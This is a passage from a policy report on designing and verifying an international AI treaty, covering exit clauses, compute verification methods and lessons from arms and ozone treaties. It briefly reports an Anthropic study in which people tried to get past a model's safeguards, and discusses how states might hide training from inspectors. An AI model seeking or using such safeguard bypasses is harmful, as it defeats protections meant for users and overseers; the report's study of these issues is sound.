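Most proposals to limit AI assume that the limits will end, because permanent ones would also prevent valuable uses. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate and the ozone layer to see how they handle this. None of them sets out conditions under which its purpose is fulfilled and it ends for everyone. Their exit clauses mostly cover a dissatisfied member that wants to leave:

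| Treaty | Duration | Notice needed to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years, after which the treaty ends for everyone |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years |
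| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months |

Several arms treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The member largely judges this for itself, which can cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

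A state might still be able to leave an AI treaty that has no exit clause. Under the general law of treaties, it usually needs the other parties' agreement or evidence that the parties meant to allow withdrawal. In narrow cases, it can also argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks one such case might arise if an outsider had a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

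An AI treaty needs a way to loosen its limits as well as a way out. If it caps training compute, members can raise the cap in steps as they become better prepared. Finke grades possible conditions for doing this partly on whether they track the real danger, whether members can tell that they have been met, and how much freedom they leave each country:

| Condition for loosening the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Main weakness |
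|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all members must agree | Medium | High | Low | Limits may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race on the day it ends |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Members may dispute the reason |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Someone could stage an incident to keep the limits |
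| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | States may never create it, and it could become too powerful |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody has agreed how to measure it |
| A condition that members define later | Not graded | Not graded | High | They may fail to agree |

A rating of "medium" seems too high for the absence of incidents. Finke acknowledges that an incident-free period under strict limits does not show that development would be safe without those limits.

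Preparedness means progress in making AI safe and in helping society withstand it. It tracks the danger best, but any test of it could mislead. In one study, Anthropic paid people to look for an input that would get past a model's safeguards on all ten test questions. They found none in about 3,000 hours. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limits based on the first result would have done so too soon.

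Finke therefore recommends setting the limits first and later working out the conditions for loosening them. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to agree to these conditions. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the details until later, but it imposed no binding limits in the meantime.

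A country that wants to race could defeat this plan by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite weakness. It has no end date, and the US and China must both agree to loosen it, so either could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed. Finke suggests letting a subset of members approve the conditions. Another solution would be to keep the limits during a deadlock but require members to vote again every year.

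Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The reasoning considers a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and begins building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. If members can leave within that time, they can resume larger training runs by the time the outsider is ready. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could have an eight-month head start.

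Four months is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that an earlier study examined. It is also short enough only if members notice the construction as soon as it begins. If they took two months to notice, the outsider would be ready two months before they could leave. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

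Scher and colleagues chose 12 months because they worry more about the country that leaves. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could still act against it afterwards, with military force as a last resort. If a departing country could keep its chips, four months might not give the others enough time to respond. But a powerful country might refuse to join a treaty that required it to give up its chips before leaving.

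### Whether to draft before governments are ready

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks most of this design work is premature. His *The Early Death of International AI Governance* argues that clever designs rarely lead countries to make such agreements. The naval arms race that continued after the First World War stopped in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

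Leicht argues that governments have no comparable reason to limit AI together. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and inspections would expose secrets that it and China both want to protect. Smaller countries have little leverage over either. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and their views may change completely during years of negotiation. He gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer products and almost failed when AI became a major political issue.

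Leicht expects leaders to make narrow deals in a hurry after a cyberattack, an engineered disease or an arms race that has become too expensive. His main example is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one danger from one country.

The US-China channel, which was created after he wrote, fits his prediction fairly well. It is narrow, the two presidents agreed to it directly, and their officials had discussed AI during trade talks. But it did not take a catastrophe to bring the presidents together, so modest agreements may be possible earlier than he expected.

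Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but they argue that governments will need measures ready to adopt when that changes. Leaders might choose a compute limit overnight, but they could not train inspectors or find the world's AI chips that quickly. The draft therefore includes possible early stages, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel resembles one of these.

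Leicht also wants proposals ready "in the drawer", as long as they are short and leaders can adopt one part without the rest. He cites Versailles in 1919, where negotiators under political pressure ignored their experts and made a disastrous peace. He therefore disagrees with Scher and colleagues mainly about what to prepare. A complete treaty is useful for showing which parts depend on one another, as the compute limit depends on the limit on research. But in a crisis, governments are more likely to use separate pieces, such as a definition of a reportable incident, a register of large chip clusters or a temporary compute cap with its own exit clause. Drafters should therefore make each piece workable alone where possible and state which ones would fail without the others.

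## Checking whether states keep an AI agreement

A country that limits its own AI needs a way to check whether its rivals have done the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the agreed rules. Verification is hard for AI because outsiders can see very little of a training run, and the records that would prove compliance contain a developer's most valuable secrets.

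### Turning a promise into a checkable claim

Nobody can check a promise to develop AI responsibly, so negotiators have to turn it into what *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls "checkable claims". Two examples are "this model passed its tests before anyone used it widely" and "no training run in this country has used more than 10²⁴ FLOP".

Checking that a model in use is the one that passed its tests is easier than checking that a state has carried out no banned training runs. For the tests, a developer can give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights that does not reveal them. If the model in use produces the same string as the model that passed, they are the same model. To show that no banned run took place, a government has to account for all its large groups of chips, since one secret run would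 make its claim false.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four questions:

1. Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
2. Did that computing follow the rules?
3. Did the country's known data centres do anything else?
4. Does the country have data centres or large collections of chips that it has not declared?

A government that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest, so good answers to three of the four questions cannot make up for a poor answer to the remaining one.

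In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum in November, Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification. Oversight-based verification relies on people, such as inspectors. Proof-based verification uses mathematics or cryptography to show that a claim is true. Infrastructure-based verification builds monitoring into chips and data centres. Shih and colleagues note that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

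### Why large training runs are easier to detect

Chips rarely reach their top speed during training. Suppose each one performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the peak of Nvidia's H100. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips would then take:

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

| Size of run | On 1,000 chips | On 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
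| 10²² FLOP | 7 hours | 18 days |

Anyone who wants to finish the larger run in a reasonable time therefore needs hundreds of chips. At the 2025 price in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million. They would draw up to 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, while sixteen chips draw only about as much power as a home car charger.

At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will soon be within reach of a small group:

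| Years from now | Computing needed for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 333 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 111 | 201 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 37 | 67 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 | 22 days |

After four years, the project would fit in a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would cut five years of work on 16 chips to about eight months.

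The computing used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so these models still require enormous data centres. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a particular ability out of reach forever. But it can let governments oversee the newest models while preparing defences against abilities that will later spread.

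Baker and colleagues also limit their findings to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 16 times the draft treaty's threshold for a ban and 1,600 times its lower threshold. Their optimism about verification therefore may not apply to limits that low.

### The methods, starting with the most ready

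| Method | What it can detect | What a rival learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Little alone, but they give inspectors something to check | Where the chips are and, in some designs, what they do | Ready |
| Chip counts and sales records | Missing or diverted chips | Who owns how many chips | Feasible for new chips, harder for old ones |
| Satellite and power data | Large data centres | Nothing the host has to hand over | Mature, but cannot show what the chips compute |
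| Inspections | Hidden rooms, and missing or altered equipment | The site's layout and equipment | Long used in arms control, new to AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on the questions allowed | Could start soon, but reliability is unknown |
| Checks on computing | False descriptions of work, and undeclared work | Possibly model secrets, unless the analysis is sealed off | Designs and early experiments |
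| Features in chips | Almost anything the chip does | Very little, if the features are secure | Some exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

### Declarations and chip records

Governments could begin by requiring companies to declare their large clusters of chips and what they use them for. Declaring who owns the clusters might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Fully declaring how the chips are used is much more sensitive because it could mean disclosing a model's weights, code and training data.

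Inspectors can compare the declared clusters with manufacturers' sales records. Cloud companies also keep useful records, including the type of chips each customer rents, the hours used and the power drawn, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Inspectors can check a register of chips by asking to see a random sample. Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

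This works only for chips on the register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that put Nvidia's H100 shipments at half a million in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, before any treaty required buyers to register them. If governments found 99 per cent of 2 million chips, the missing 20,000 could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 35 hours. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Tracking only new chips would therefore leave a low limit unenforceable for years.

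### Satellites and inspectors

A government can use satellites to look for large data centres without its rival's permission. Infrared images can help reveal a large data centre, and so can its demand for electricity. By early 2025, developers' largest projects were approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. Running at maximum power, 100,000 H100 chips would draw 70 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A cluster of 1,000 is much easier to hide because many ordinary factories use as much power.

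A country could also build underground or underwater, disguise a data centre as another kind of building, or divide the work among many small sites. Each option has drawbacks. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with underwater data centres, for instance, so a government that hired one would increase the number of people who could reveal the secret.

Inspectors can visit suspicious sites, compare buildings with their plans, count the chips and install cameras and seals that show whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. Nuclear inspectors already do similar work. The host country's staff can accompany the inspectors throughout, which limits what the inspectors learn by accident. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, which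 could make visits more acceptable.

Baker and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not show how it is used. Inspections are good at finding hidden equipment but poor at determining whether visible equipment is being used to break the rules.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Leading models take many people to build, some of whom might report treaty violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A treaty could offer rewards and anonymity to staff who report violations. It could also give all staff regular private meetings with inspectors, so that their employer could not tell who had reported a violation. Limiting the inspectors' questions to the treaty's rules would protect other secrets.

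If each person who knows about a violation had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent with 287 people and 18 per cent with 20. The real chances are unknown and would not be independent, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know about a violation, so a report becomes less likely.

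Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, but their findings may be hard to use in public. A government that explains how it knows about a secret data centre may lose its source. Smaller countries would also have to trust what larger ones told them.

### Checking what a data centre computes

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it:

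1. The developer records its code, data and intermediate versions of the model, and gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each.
2. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random.
3. The developer sends the files for those stretches to a secure data centre, where the inspectors' chips repeat the computing.
4. If the results do not roughly match the developer's records, the declaration is probably false.

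The two countries would guard the secure data centre together. The developer's country would control everything that left the building, so inspectors would receive little more than a pass or a fail. The inspecting country would supply and operate the chips so that it could trust the result. A developer might still invent records that pass the test, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against this.

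Repeating a declared run also does not show that the chips did nothing else. Power meters might help, because undeclared work uses electricity. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much computing a cheat could hide from the meters. In the worst case, inspectors with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, which is no real limit. A cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 per cent. When inspectors could repeat the declared work and the rules restricted the operator as much as possible, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

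In a data centre with 10,000 chips as fast as those in the earlier example, even a hidden share of 5.9 per cent would equal 590 chips, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about seven weeks. Power readings would be much more useful for checking a higher limit.

If a treaty restricts training but allows people to use existing models, inspectors must be able to tell the two apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified training with 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power and network traffic. But the operators were cooperating, and at that accuracy the software would misclassify about 500 of every 10,000 jobs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier against operators who try to deceive it, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes measurements from an Nvidia H200 of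 training concealed within ordinary use. Nobody has yet shown that such methods work across a country's data centres.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from answering customers, because the model spends much of this training writing attempts at a task, which uses the chips in much the same way. A treaty might also need to restrict the use of a model that is already dangerous. Compliance with that restriction would be harder to check than compliance with limits on training, because a few people with a small cluster can run a model that took thousands of chips to train.

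Network taps, devices that record data passing between chips or groups of chips, could give inspectors more detail than power meters. But recording everything inside a large cluster would require manufacturers to redesign some of its equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic without relying on a chip that both countries trust, but the paper only outlines the design.

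Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. That seems optimistic for a whole country, since precise checks might need a device for every chip, which could mean millions in total.

### Proofs that reveal no secrets

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could in principle let a developer prove that it had followed a rule without showing anyone the underlying data. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

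Zero-knowledge proofs can confirm some simple claims, such as that two files are identical, without revealing the underlying data. Harack and colleagues find that these proofs still take far too much computing to use on large AI systems and may not suit some questions about AI at all. For now, a jointly guarded data centre is a more realistic way to protect secrets, although each country would have to trust its own guards and equipment.

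### Features in the chips

The most thorough method would have the chips themselves keep records. Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved basic software, which could log each job and sign the log. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's part. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety tests. Confidential computing is therefore closer to practical use for checking that a developer tested a model than for checking that nobody trained one in secret.

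Current chips are probably not secure enough to resist a government that owns them and wants to cheat. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Engineers often cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and even new chips would not satisfy a country that distrusted the manufacturer. China and the United States would each have reason to worry about secret functions in the other's chips.

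Some designs would also prevent a chip from running forbidden work. This would enforce the agreement as well as detect violations, but whoever controlled the permissions might be able to shut down another country's AI. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

### How sure a state needs to be

Harack and colleagues note that no country has ever been able to verify a treaty perfectly. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a country's chips and conclude that the treaty's purpose determines whether the other 20 per cent matters. If the country had a million chips, the 200,000 outside the system could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under four hours. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would take them nearly five months, giving inspectors much longer to find it.

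If inspectors had a 20 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project, they would have about a 67 per cent chance of discovering one that lasted five months (1 − 0.8⁵).

In the earlier example of two rivals who both greatly fear an AI catastrophe, each should limit its AI if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other is complying. Suppose a country starts out 50 per cent sure and its inspectors then find nothing. Its new level of confidence is:

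0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × chance that the inspectors would have missed a violation)

For the one-month project, this gives 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56 per cent, which is too low. For the five-month project, it gives about 75 per cent, which is enough. The same inspectors could therefore support a treaty that limits only very large runs but not one with a much lower limit.

A more suspicious country needs better inspections. If it starts out only 20 per cent sure that the other side is complying, its inspectors must catch more than 87.5 per cent of violations. Two independent methods that each catch 67 per cent would together catch about 89 per cent. But the methods are not independent if the same trick defeats both, such as hiding chips in a building that neither satellite analysts nor inspectors know about.

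A state also has to be able to respond in time. Even reliable evidence may be of little use if it arrives after a rival has trained a dangerous model. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the suspicious cluster or limited penalties. These steps would help keep a false alarm from ending the treaty, but each one gives a cheating state more time.

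By these standards, the United States and China could probably sign an agreement now on reporting incidents or sharing knowledge of AI's risks, because neither would lose much if the other cheated. They could not yet rely on a strict limit on training. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing the necessary measures. Funding has been small. One of the leading designs would put tamper-proof monitoring around AI chips, and grants for research on it came to $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s.

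## How well treaties on dangerous technologies have worked

In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest attempt to measure how treaties perform in general, a synthesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. The agreements on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, which people who want a treaty on frontier AI often cite, may be exceptions.

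### The broadest evidence

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, describes a review of statistical studies of treaties between more than two countries. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 such studies, of which only 82 were strong and detailed enough to pool in a meta-analysis. Trade and finance treaties consistently did what their members intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

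Some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, possibly because repressive governments won praise for signing it and faced no penalty for ignoring it. The strongest evidence of a treaty reducing child labour concerned a trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

The team also found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to help, which counts against AI proposals that rely on reporting. The Paris climate agreement has the same weakness. Finke notes that only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted their national plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

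Smaller negotiations also seemed to produce stronger treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier suggests that a handful of countries may already think alike or feel more accountable to one another. Large groups may also weaken a text until everyone can accept it. For AI, this favours starting with the United States and China.

These findings about design are only correlations. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to another treaty would achieve less than the results imply. Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, probably because members profit from keeping them and can retaliate against a country that cheats.

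### What an average can and cannot show

The synthesis analysed 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties. It left out agreements between only two countries, which include most of the nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow and would include a US-China deal on AI. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties either have not worked or have not been studied rigorously enough to show that they did. The evidence therefore better supports calling treaties unproven than calling them failures.

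Even for trade treaties, estimated effects vary widely in size. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* (Campos, Larch and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,547 estimates of how the World Trade Organization and its predecessor affected trade, and some were negative.

To compare studies of child labour with studies of pollution, the Hoffman team converted every result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that improved an outcome by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points, would have a Z-statistic of 5, while one that improved an outcome by 50 per cent, with a standard error of 40 points, would have a Z-statistic of only 1.25. A small effect that is easy to count can therefore score higher than a large one that is hard to count, and the score does not reflect how much each outcome matters.

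The effect of a treaty is hard to measure because countries choose which treaties to join. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so comparing members with non-members would credit the treaty with a decision South Africa had already made. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that treaties often "screen" countries, attracting those already inclined to comply, instead of constraining them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint.

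Treaties meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to study. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance of 50 years without one would then be 61 per cent (0.99⁵⁰), up from 36 per cent (0.98⁵⁰), so 50 years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the treaty had worked. To judge such treaties, researchers have to look at particular cases and ask what governments did, what they wanted and what they gave up.

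### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica. At first the treaty only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

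Several features made countries join and comply:

- Members could not buy the restricted chemicals from non-members, and later could not sell to them either. A country that stayed out risked losing both its suppliers and its customers.
- Developing countries got ten more years to comply. They also got money from the Multilateral Fund, which has approved more than $4 billion and WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes as helping them meet their obligations. China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to create it.
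- A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. DuPont, with about a quarter of the market, came out in favour of international limits in 1986.
- Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote, which binds every member without a new round of ratification.

Members used that last power quickly, and by 1992 they had replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 1996. They are still revising the treaty. IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) describes them as finishing the phase-out of one generation of substitutes while reducing the next. The treaty has eliminated 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, and scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around mid-century.

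The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Montreal Protocol would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. A simulation led by NASA scientists found that two thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC use had gone uncontrolled and kept growing by 3 per cent a year.

That assumption probably makes the treaty look somewhat better than it was. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and some countries would have cut further on their own as the damage became obvious. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the early reductions were largely voluntary, since many countries had cut emissions by more than the treaty yet required. But this argument does not explain why nearly every developing country later gave up CFCs too, for which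 the treaty's trade limits and funding are a much better explanation.

The treaty's most serious known violation became known in 2018, when scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported that annual emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, where environmental investigators found foam factories using the chemical. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

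Scientists discovered that factories in China were violating the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11 by measuring the atmosphere, not by reading official reports. Gas released in Shandong eventually reaches a monitoring station in Hawaii, so scientists could check the whole world's compliance without entering a factory. Even so, it took about five years to establish that something was wrong. The delay was tolerable because ozone recovers slowly and one country's extra emissions could do only limited damage in that time. AI training leaves no equivalent trace, and a rival could train several generations of models in five years.

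The treaty also largely exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its drafters thought very little would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that emissions of these chemicals have turned out larger than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that these emissions and debris from space could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. An AI treaty that exempted research or internal use could develop a similar problem.

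### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. Those other members also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. According to Finke, governments accepted such unusual inspections out of fear. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

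Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many experts predicted in the 1960s. It is hard to establish whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the reason. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* discusses 13 statistical studies. Six linked membership in the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

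In the most careful study, published in 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. Members had a 1.14 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, about a sixth of the 6.65 per cent chance for non-members.

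This method can match countries only on traits researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has a strong reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far but warns that nobody may ever settle the question. American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan probably also mattered, and their effect is hard to separate from the treaty's.

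CSIS also describes how the treaty can restrain a country that no longer wants to be in it. If one government joins in good faith and a later one wants nuclear weapons, inspectors are already in the country, and expelling them would reveal the plan. An AI treaty could have a similar effect if it put monitoring equipment into data centres while governments were still cautious.

Iraq evaded inspections while it was a member in good standing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, but the rules of the time mostly confined them to material the country had declared. After the Gulf War in 1991, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never been allowed to see.

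The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement called the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare far more of their nuclear activities. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries now have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so a country planning to cheat can refuse it.

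North Korea's case was different because inspectors caught it. In 1992, their samples showed that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next year, suspended that decision just before it took effect, and left in 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* names three things that make an arms agreement viable: the ability to detect a serious violation, detection in time, and the response. In North Korea the response failed. Negotiations and sanctions only delayed the programme, and a war might have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul.

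CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that North Korea is the only country to have left the treaty, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Three holdouts would be too many for an AI treaty if one of them could train a frontier model.

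### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries, including Russia, have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for over a decade. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

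The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, so the treaty bound it to a decision it had already made. The treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, which wanted to continue its program. Some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and inspections might have reduced that suspicion.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would be unlikely to catch violations, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can look much alike, and that inspections would expose companies' secrets. Governments will hear both arguments against inspecting AI laboratories.

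The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It restricts trade in the most dangerous chemicals with countries that have not joined. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in total, and inspectors verified that all of them were destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

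The destruction of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the clearest successes in disarmament, though the treaty was not responsible for all of it. Congress had ordered the destruction of much of the American stockpile in 1985, because the weapons were old, dangerous to store and of little military use. The convention's clear contribution was proof that other countries were destroying theirs.

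Inspectors can confirm that a country has destroyed its declared weapons much more easily than they can confirm that it has no undeclared ones. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. The following March, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy in England, and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

Syria's case is worse. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation had removed them from the country by June 2014, during a civil war. But the government had kept some weapons. UN and OPCW investigators found that it used sarin again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people. Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators'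 mandate. The convention's members took away Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty. In 2025, after the government had fallen, the OPCW still suspected that more than 100 sites were connected to the old programme.

Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from Syria during its war probably saved many lives, but Syria agreed to it only under a credible threat of force. *Our WMD treaties are working* concludes that agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have curbed the weapons' spread and use, though some have been more effective than others. That seems fair for the chemical and nuclear treaties but generous for the biological one, given the Soviet biological weapons programme.

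### Bans made before a technology was in wide use

Most of these treaties dealt with weapons or products that already existed in large quantities. A treaty on future AI would be more like the few bans that governments agreed to before a technology had spread.

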